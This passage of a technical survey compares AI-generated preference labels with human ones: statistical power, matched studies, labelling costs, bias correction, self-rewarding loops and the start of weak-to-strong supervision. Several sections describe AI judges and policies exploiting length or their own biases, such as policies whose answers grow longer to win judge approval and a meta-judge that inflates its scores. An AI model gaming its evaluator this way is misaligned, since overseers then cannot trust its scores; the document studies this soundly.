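Suppose raters truly prefer one policy 52% of the time. With n independent judgments, the observed share varies around the true share p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). By the usual 5% standard, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as significant. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (a power of 80%), the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Together, these two distances must equal the gap of 0.02:

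0.02 = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² = (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0004 ≈ 4,900

The requirement falls quickly for larger gaps, to about 780 judgments for a true share of 55% and just under 200 for 60%.

A two-point gap is realistic to look for. If RLHF beats the baseline 73% of the time and RLAIF beats it 71% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model RLHF would beat RLAIF about 52.5% of the time.

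Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their tasks and experiments, with three raters judging the same set of responses in each. Raters who see the same two summaries tend to agree, so three ratings of one pair provide less information than one rating each of three pairs. If a third of the instances went to one comparison, it had the equivalent of between 700 and 2,100 independent judgments. That is enough to detect a true lead of about 5 points with 700 judgments or 3 points with 2,100. The study is therefore good evidence against a large gap between RLAIF and RLHF on these two tasks, but it can't rule out a small one.

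Results also vary from one experiment to another. An RLAIF policy that used the detailed labelling prompt beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main test and 67% in the experiment on prompts. This four-point difference is larger than the one between RLAIF and RLHF. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise from raters, but measuring how much the policies vary from run to run requires training them repeatedly.

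A team that wants to claim two policies are equal should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. A 50% win rate from 700 independent judgments has a 95% interval of about 46.3% to 53.7%. This would support a claim that the policies are equal to within five percentage points, but not to within two.

### A strong judge or weak demonstrations?

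A policy's lead over its baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that popular open-source recipes took their demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and their preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The gain from the feedback step might therefore come from using GPT-4 at all, and collecting feedback might not be the best way to use that model.

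One test compared RLAIF with plain SFT by training a range of open models on the same set of prompts. For RLAIF, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, because further demonstrations added little. It then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%, using direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs. For SFT, a model was trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference labels.

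RLAIF improved on imitating GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points in win rate. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback step added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Feedback on the student's own responses improves the student, but those responses rarely include the best ones, so feedback has little chance to reinforce them. Imitating the imperfect teacher works better. Feedback could work better than imitation once the student sometimes writes better responses than the teacher does. This matters for frontier model developers, who may have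 no stronger teacher to imitate.

The experiment has no human-feedback arm, so it can't show whether AI labels are better or worse than human ones. The model that gave the feedback also scored the final policies, with the same prompt. This should have favoured RLAIF, which makes the success of plain imitation more surprising. But a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favour imitation.

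The same question applies to Lee's baseline for summaries, which learned from summaries written by Reddit users. These were not especially good, since raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to them 79% of the time and the RLHF policy's 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not report how the small model would have done if it had imitated summaries by the large PaLM 2. The 71% win rate therefore shows that AI feedback improved this baseline, but not that feedback was the best use of the larger model. The comparison between RLAIF and RLHF is safer because both policies started from the same baseline.

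Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT would also be enough with human data, since people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

### Later matched comparisons

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, also kept the response pairs fixed and changed only the labels. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a tiny model, OPT-125M, on the human labels for part of the data, then used it to label the rest. A separate reward model scored policies trained on OPT-125M's labels as high as, or higher than, policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs. For a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, OPT-125M's labels worked better than GPT-4's.

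This is less surprising given that OPT-125M had learned from thousands of human labels for this task, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The result shows that a small model can extend a set of human labels to new pairs and perhaps correct some careless ones, but it doesn't show that a team could do without the human labels. When OPT-125M disagreed with the human label, its choice was the better response nearly half the time by Tao and Li's measure. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare the policies on 100 prompts, and win rates were near 50%. This check adds little evidence because the margin of error with 100 judgments is about 10 points either way.

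In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that AI labels did worse on the same dataset. They trained policies with DPO on either human or GPT-4o labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' outputs with those of an SFT baseline. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on human labels won 55.7% of comparisons and the one trained on GPT-4o labels won 49.2%, so the AI labels brought no improvement over SFT. On Reddit summaries, the two win rates were close, at 60.2% and 59.2%.

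The labelling prompt may partly explain why GPT-4o's labels failed on dialogue when PaLM 2's had matched human ones. Lee and colleagues tested several prompts for each task and treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Xu and colleagues deliberately did little prompt tuning, because a company that fine-tunes models for customers often can't see all of those customers' data. A good summary is also easier to describe in a prompt than the way one particular group of crowdworkers weighs helpfulness against harm. The two teams also used different training methods and evaluators, so this explanation is a guess.

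Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal cost instead of equal numbers of pairs. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used another language model to judge the results. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. They also tried $13,000 of human data, which they equated with 10,000 pairs. This beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none of them on summaries.

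This test is useful for budgeting, but it can't isolate the effect of the labels. In the synthetic arm, a model also wrote the prompts and responses. Both arms used the preferred responses as demonstrations for SFT. The human-labelled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones, so the synthetic arm probably had better demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues identified this confound, and it fits the results for summaries. About 5,200 synthetic pairs, worth $100, brought most of the synthetic gain, yet the human arm was still behind with 10,000. The lower price of synthetic data can't explain that, because here the human arm had more pairs.

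Human datasets also differed greatly. The comparisons from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), whose annotators followed written guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left every model worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the noisy preference signal. But Lee and colleagues had found that neither human nor AI labels for this dataset gave a meaningful improvement after length correction. The responses were probably part of the problem too, since new labels didn't help and forum comments are a poor model for an assistant's answers.

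### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model for summarization on both human and AI labels and found no significant difference from RLHF alone. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for RLHF, and won 48% of direct comparisons with RLHF. One might expect a mixture to work better than either kind of label alone, because people and models make different mistakes.

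Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing the two either. They spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. The mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even with 95% of the budget spent on human data, there were nearly seven synthetic pairs for each human pair.

Xu and colleagues had more success by choosing which pairs people should label. Their method works in rounds:

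1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. For each pair, the researchers compute how far the reward model scores the "preferred" response above the other one. A small or negative gap suggests that the label may be wrong.
3. People label a batch of these suspicious pairs.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times over, and from the AI labels that look most reliable.
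5. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

Policies trained with human labels for only 6% to 7% of the data won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT baseline on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on summaries. Both figures are higher than those for fully human labels. When people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, the win rates were 52.5% and 59.8%, so the choice of pairs matters more than mixing human and AI labels. But the method also removes doubtful pairs from the reward model's training data, so a fairer comparison would have used human labels cleaned in the same way.

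### Missing comparisons

In medicine, the closest evidence is about judging responses, not training on those judgments. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a language model agreed with the majority of clinicians on overall preference 70.3% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues 65.5% of the time. The model could therefore plausibly stand in for one clinician when comparing responses. This doesn't establish that its labels would train an equally good policy, as the mismatch between Lee's reward models and policies shows. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

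*HelpSteer3-Preference* provides human comparisons for code and languages other than English, which a team could relabel with a model to repeat Lee's design. With code, the team would have to separate style from correctness. The annotation guidelines included style, such as readable comments, and a reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored just 65.5% and 54.8% on the code sections of two benchmarks.

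Searches found no matched training comparison in medicine, code or languages other than English, and none at the scale of current frontier models. Banerjee and colleagues also leave frontier scale an open question. The evidence that AI labels can match human ones therefore comes from small policies, and the best of that evidence used models from 2023. Today's AI judges are much stronger, but so are the policies they judge, and it isn't clear which change matters more.

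### A checklist for a fair test

- Give both sources the same prompts and response pairs. If the AI arm also gets new prompts or responses, describe the test as a comparison of whole pipelines.
- Start both policies from the same model, and put similar effort into the AI's prompt and the human raters' instructions.
- Add a policy that simply imitates the labeller's own answers, and another whose labeller is no larger than the policy.
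- Train the policies and compare their outputs. Label agreement and reward-model accuracy are not substitutes.
- Use evaluators who supplied none of the training labels, and hold both policies to the same written standard.
- Correct for length, and measure helpfulness whenever you measure harmlessness.
- Before collecting ratings, decide what difference would matter and how many independent judgments you need to detect it. Three ratings of one pair don't count as three.
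- Repeat the training at least once to see how much the result moves.

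## The cost of labels and where human ones still pay

For summaries and helpful dialogue, AI labels trained about as good a policy as human labels did. Where that holds, the main reason to choose AI labels is price. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, though the ratio depends heavily on the model and the people being compared.

### The six-cent label

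The estimate was for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. PaLM 2 did the labelling, but Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's prices at the time, $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. With 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation in each of the two passes, a label costs

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057

The estimate for human labeling uses Google Cloud's price for classification tasks, about $0.11 per 50 words. At that rate, labeling a post and its two summaries, 304 words in total, costs $0.67, about 12 times the AI price.

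The AI figure seems too low because it leaves out the cost of processing the prompt a second time, with the explanation attached, before the judge gives its verdict. At full price, this second pass brings the label to about $0.11, a sixth of the human price, but storing the processed prompt between the two steps would avoid most of the extra cost.

Model prices change often, so the formula is more useful than the answer. The last three rows below use round prices for illustration, not any provider's list:

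| Judge | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Tokens per pass (read / written) | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | $30 / $60 | 830 / 61 | $0.057 |
| The same with the second reading | $30 / $60 | 1,721 / 62 | $0.111 |
| Cheaper model, short explanation | $3 / $15 | 1,721 / 62 | $0.012 |
| Cheaper model, long reasoning | $3 / $15 | 830 / 2,000 | $0.065 |
| Very cheap model, long reasoning | $0.30 / $1.50 | 830 / 2,000 | $0.0065 |

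An AI judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens can cost as much per label as GPT-4 did in 2023, even if its tokens are several times cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 budgets come to about 2 cents per synthetic pair, including the prompt and both responses.

### What a person costs

The price of human labels varies even more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. The team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost was probably higher. Banerjee's budgets imply $1.30 per human pair.

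Careful specialist work costs much more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA collected three to five independent judgements of each pair, each with a written reason. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. An average conversation with its two responses is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At Google Cloud's 2023 rate, one judgement would cost about $2.20 and a finished pair $6.60 to $11, before any premium for expertise. The whole dataset of 40,476 pairs would cost roughly $270,000 to $450,000. These figures are estimates, not what NVIDIA paid.

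The price advantage of AI labels can range from less than twofold, when a long-reasoning judge replaces a quick annotator, to around a thousandfold, when a cheap judge replaces a panel of specialists. But a cheap judge is least likely to be an adequate substitute when it replaces specialists.

### Costs outside the price per label

Lee and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out training the annotators, any premium for experts, and setting up the AI labelling.

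Human labelling also needs supervision. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, annotators will give random labels to save effort. Monitoring them is harder than in tasks such as image classification, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different responses. The trained model's quality doesn't help much either, because it can be measured only after training and reflects all the annotators' labels together.

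With an AI judge, the main fixed cost is finding a prompt that works. Lee and colleagues compared prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task. They already had these labels, but a team starting a new task would have to buy them. At $0.67 each, 3,500 labels cost about $2,300. Suppose that writing and testing the prompt takes another $5,000 of an engineer's time. With AI labels at 11 cents, the team breaks even at about 13,000 pairs. Cutting the AI price to 1 cent only lowers this to about 11,000, because by then nearly all the cost is in the set-up. A team that needs 5,000 labels may be better off paying people, however cheap models become. (Human labelling has set-up costs too, which would lower the break-even point.)

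Running an AI judge during reinforcement learning can cost more than labelling the data. The roughly 900,000 direct scores for Lee's summarisation policy would cost about $11,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, assuming 400-token prompts. Labelling all 92,000 pairs once would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that a judge that writes a critique before each score uses over 100 times as much computation per score as an ordinary reward model. Averaging 32 critiques multiplied that computation by 32 and raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.2% to 85.5%. The paper recommends these judges for small evaluations rather than for reinforcement learning.

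AI labels can also carry legal restrictions. OpenAI's terms of use limit some commercial uses of data labelled by GPT-4, which is one reason NVIDIA paid people to label data instead.

### What more labels buy

Collecting cheap labels in bulk is worthwhile only if the extra labels help. UltraFeedback, an early test of this in 2023, used GPT-4 to label responses instead of crowdworkers, whose work on earlier datasets had often been poor. GPT-4's labels were better than careless human ones, but they could be only as good as its judgement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that GPT-4 chose the better response 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while the best reward models trained on careful human labels did substantially better.

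Liu and colleagues later used the same method to train a reward model on each of 39 open datasets, and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks. UltraFeedback scored 68.8% and NVIDIA's human-labelled data 68.2%. The datasets differ in size and prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but human annotation gave no overall advantage. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9%, below the 69.4% of the best single dataset.

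Human labels had a clearer advantage in predicting the preferences of the people who gave them. A dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two models' answers, averaged only 61.7% but had the highest score, 69.4%, on a benchmark made from votes on the same site.

The largest measured curve comes from votes that cost nothing to collect. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, made 15 million pairs from answers on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on three kinds of test:

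- On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or is well written but off topic, loss kept falling as a power law in the number of pairs, for every size of model. Each doubling of the data therefore cut the loss by a similar proportion.
- On questions with a correct answer, larger models improved in this way on more of the tests, while small models improved little or not at all.
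- On subjective preferences, there was no clear improvement with more data.

Style may be one reason the subjective curve is flat. The models became more neutral about length and richness during training, while some of the subjective tests reward those features. More StackExchange votes can't train a model to favor those features if StackExchange's users don't favor them.

The source of the pairs mattered as well as the quantity. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on StackExchange scored 72.5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle errors and misleading style, while models trained on Reddit and Quora scored about 61%. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone raised the score to 75.0%, although most of the benchmark is unrelated to mathematics.

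The number of pairs explains little in NVIDIA's data. The pair counts here include some ties, which the team left out of training. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a hard question.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
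| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| All three English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

A reward model trained on the full dataset did no better than one trained on its smallest part. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes this to conflicting style preferences in the data. Response length easily influences the scores of the reward model trained on English data, unlike those of the model trained on other languages.

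Benchmark accuracy is also an unreliable measure of the labels' value. NVIDIA used both reward models to train the same 70-billion-parameter policy, which started at 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests scored by an AI judge. The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score but raised the policy's score only to 69.8, while the English one raised it to 87.0. With an older reward model that scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, the policy reached 80.7. The training prompts differed, and the AI judge may itself favor long answers, so some of this gap may reflect style rather than quality.

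### Millions of machine labels, checked by people

The strongest evidence that volume can help comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing pairs, nearly all with model-written prompts or responses, and kept 26 million after checking the labels in two stages.

In the first stage, people labelled a "gold" set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

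The second stage used no new human labels. Two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on the gold set, checked the labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Language models resolved many of the disagreements.

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final data. The true number may be closer to 100,000, since the team reports 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week over about nine months.

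In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the first small dataset barely improved the reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged about 73.5% on six benchmarks. The final model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 86% on the same six. That is a gain of at most 12.5 points for 90 times the data, or about 2 points per doubling. This estimate is rough because the 290,000 figure comes from partway through a training run on an earlier version of the data.

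The team had discarded 14 million pairs. When they swapped "preferred" and "rejected" in pairs from this pool and added them to the training data, the average over all seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%, so many of the original labels must have been wrong.

The new Skywork reward model also produced a better policy. Reinforcement learning with it raised a Llama policy's average on four benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, whereas an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6.

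Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial. In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points over the starting data, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. But these people had help. A second test separated the parts:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
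| Also a model-written description of the task and labelling guidelines | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, frontier language models and strict rules for using them | 3.2 points |

Each group of annotations covered a different sample of pairs, and the samples differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided people may be noise. Most of the benefit came from combining people with tools. A fairer test of whether the people were necessary would have given the language models the same tools. The team did add models with search to its later labelling, but it says it could not afford to run the newest reasoning models at scale. Its result is therefore good evidence against unaided labelling by early-2025 models, but weaker evidence about today's models.

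NVIDIA took the opposite approach and banned its annotators from using language models, though they could search the web. This keeps the labels independent of any model's output, which matters if the labels are later used to audit an AI judge.

### Spending a small human budget

The cheapest way to use people is to send them only some of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues did this by asking people to relabel pairs where a reward model doubted the AI's label. Liu and colleagues instead use human labels to find the reward model's weak spots. For each gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. The number of similar unlabelled pairs to fetch for labelling is

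k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 0.3, the model is wrong, and the team fetches eight similar pairs. The team fetches four at 0.55 and one at 0.95. Language models then label the fetched pairs, so each human label determines which pairs get cheap AI labels.

It's less clear which pairs people should label, but Skywork's own figures suggest starting with subjective ones. Its annotators instead started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Language models alone agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools agreed on 81% and 76%. Replacing 100 AI labels with human ones therefore gains about 6 correct labels on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. At $0.50 per human label, each extra correct label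 costs about $8.30 for objective pairs and $3.80 for subjective ones.

This assumes that subjective pairs take no longer to judge than others. It also assumes that the gold labels are right, which is doubtful when reasonable people disagree. Still, the sensible rule is to send people the pairs where their labels improve most on the AI's, rather than the pairs they find easiest.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of a $50,000 budget, with gold labels at $0.50, silver labels at $0.05 and automatic checks at $0.01 per pair. They suggest 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million automatic checks, but the gold and silver labels alone would use the whole budget. One split that fits is 50,000 gold labels ($25,000), 200,000 silver labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic checks ($15,000). Gold labels would then take half the money and cover under 3% of the pairs. They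 advise stopping when another million checked pairs adds less than about 0.3 points.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few human labels

A team can also use a small human sample to measure the AI judge's error and subtract it from all the AI labels. Suppose that people prefer the longer of two answers 50% of the time, but an AI judge prefers it 62% of the time. A team that knows neither figure wants to estimate the human one.

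A team collects 10,000 labels from an AI judge, which picks the longer answer in 62% of them. People and the judge then both label 400 random pairs. The judge picks the longer answer 252 times and people pick it 204 times, a difference of 48 out of 400, or 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate of how often people would pick the longer answer is therefore 62% − 12% = 50%.

The next table shows the typical error of each approach, in percentage points, if the judge and the people disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs.

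| Labels | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI | 1.5 | 12 |
| 10,000 AI | 0.5 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 AI | 0.05 | 12 |
| 400 human | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 AI, corrected with 400 human | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 AI, corrected with 400 human | 2.2 | 0 |

A million AI labels give a very precise estimate, but it is still wrong because the judge is biased. The correction removes the bias, but its precision is limited by the 400 human labels, so here the corrected estimate is only slightly better than one from those labels alone. The benefit grows as the judge gets better. If the judge and the people disagreed on only 20 pairs and the bias were 2 points, the corrected estimate would have an error of about 1.2 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,700 of them.

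Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the training loss. Their main method modifies the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs using AI labels − loss on the same pairs using human labels)

The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss for a given policy. If the human-labelled responses came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to those that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

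They tested it on summaries with a judge that they had deliberately biased towards length, so that it agreed with the target labels only 63.1% of the time. Using 14,764 prompts, they varied the share with target labels and compared the correction with simply mixing the two kinds of label. These are the policies' win rates against reference summaries:

| Share with target labels | Mixed | Corrected |
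|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | not applicable |

With the correction, about 1,500 target labels did at least as well as 4,400 mixed in without it. But the target labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, not people, and the same model judged these results. The gains were smaller with a second judge, from OpenAI, and at 5% the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment shows that the method can correct one model's labels towards another's. Human labels are noisier and less consistent, so the gain with real annotators could be smaller.

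Another method, which corrects the judge's estimated preferences while the policy generates new responses, was less reliable. With 30% target labels, the second judge's policy had a win rate of 63.5% with the correction and 68.8% without it.

The correction also conflicts with routing, because it needs human labels on a representative sample, while routing picks the pairs where the AI is most likely to be wrong. A team that measured the judge's bias on those pairs would overestimate it and correct too far. To avoid this, the team can either set aside part of the human labeling budget for randomly chosen pairs, or record each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

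## When the judge is no better than the model

In most of the experiments so far, the AI labels came from a model much larger than the policy. Developers of the most capable models have no larger model to use, so their judge will be no better than the policy. On specialist tasks, many of their human raters will be no better either. The low cost of AI labels is of little use if the labels are no longer accurate under these conditions.

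### How judges get worse as they shrink

Lee and colleagues labelled the same pairs of summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2. They asked about every pair in both orders, so they could also count how often each model chose the summary in the same position both times.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after the swap | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
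| Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

Position bias may explain much of the smallest model's shortfall. Suppose that when a model picks the same position in both orders, averaging its two answers gives a label no better than a coin flip. The extra-small model would then agree with people on half of the 56% of pairs where it does this, which contributes 28 points to its 62.7% agreement. The other 34.7 points would come from the remaining 44% of pairs, so its agreement there would be 79%. The same calculation gives 80% for the small model and 84% for the large one. The true gap between the models on these remaining pairs is probably wider, because the averaged labels are probably slightly better than coin flips, and correcting for that lowers the smallest model's figure most.

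Noisy labels are fairly harmless because a policy can still learn from them. The reward model trained on the extra-small model's labels was 66.4% accurate on human comparisons, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the large model's labels, but the resulting policies did almost equally well against the baseline.

The large model's 78.0% isn't directly comparable to the 73% to 77% rate at which people labelling this dataset agree with one another. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human annotator had been very confident, so the model had an easier test.

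### A model that judges its own answers

In one of Lee's experiments, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, and the policy still improved. The experiment covered a single round of training. If the improved policy is also a better judge, a developer could use it to label data for the next round and repeat the process.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on two small sets of human data. One had 3,200 examples of good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, which they made by having a model explain and score responses and then keeping the scores that matched people's rankings. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

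1. A separate model, which stays fixed, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, unless they tie.
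5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which takes over both jobs.

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| | Human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
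| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge over two rounds of self-training without any new human judgements, but people had already taught it most of what it knew about judging. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before training on the 1,630 judging examples. Those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and self-training added another 3.0.

The win rate rose by about 5 points in each round, with no slowdown yet. It's hard to know how much of this gain came from better answers, since the responses more than doubled in length and AI judges tend to rate long answers higher. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but people like long answers too.

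The gains were also uneven. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues think the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They expected the improvement to level off, but ran only two rounds and could not see where it would.

### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding probably levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge, so the answers eventually become too good for the judge to assess reliably. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding a third role. After writing and judging answers, the model acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgements.

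The team started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and had it score every response 11 times. For each prompt, they took the response whose scores varied most and had the model compare pairs of those judgements, in both orders. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its best judgement to its worst, alongside the usual training on answers. To keep responses short, they chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

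They ran self-rewarding with the same length control for comparison. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding gained 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth, when meta-rewarding gained another 4.0. On the harder prompts of Arena Hard, self-rewarding fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round and meta-rewarding rose from 27.6% to 29.1%, but both changes are within the margin of error.

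So meta-rewarding probably does postpone the plateau, but there is less evidence that it does so by improving the judge. The team tested the judges on 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4. After four rounds, the meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of them, the self-rewarding judge on 53.0%, and the original Llama model on 56.0%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is more than 7 points. In another test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses and GPT-4 checked the choice. Both judges ended at about 64%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but this didn't last.

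The meta-judge's own biases help to explain this. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. Training the judge on those choices raised the average score it gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer gets close to full marks, the scores can hardly distinguish a good answer from a better one. The meta-judge also increasingly preferred whichever judgement came first. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the last two rounds again trained only the answers.

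Another reason for shrinking gains is more basic. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a stripped-down version of the loop in which the reward for a response is simply the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Suppose the next policy maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty, with the current model π as the reference. The best next policy is then

π_next(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × exp( log π(y | x) / β ) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

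With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the split becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two and 96 to 4 after three. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 4% if the second is. The loop makes the model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct.

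A model with a judging prompt can do better than this, because it may recognise a good answer that it would seldom write, but it still has only its own knowledge. Later research has extended the method without clearly overcoming this limit. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, since earlier versions did poorly in mathematics. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), most self-improvement frameworks still concentrate on the outputs rather than the judge. In mathematics and code, a program that checks answers can supply outside information, but elsewhere that information usually has to come from people or a different model.

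### Learning from a weaker teacher

A judge can be worse than the policy and still be useful. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models much more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the people:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
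2. Have the teacher label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

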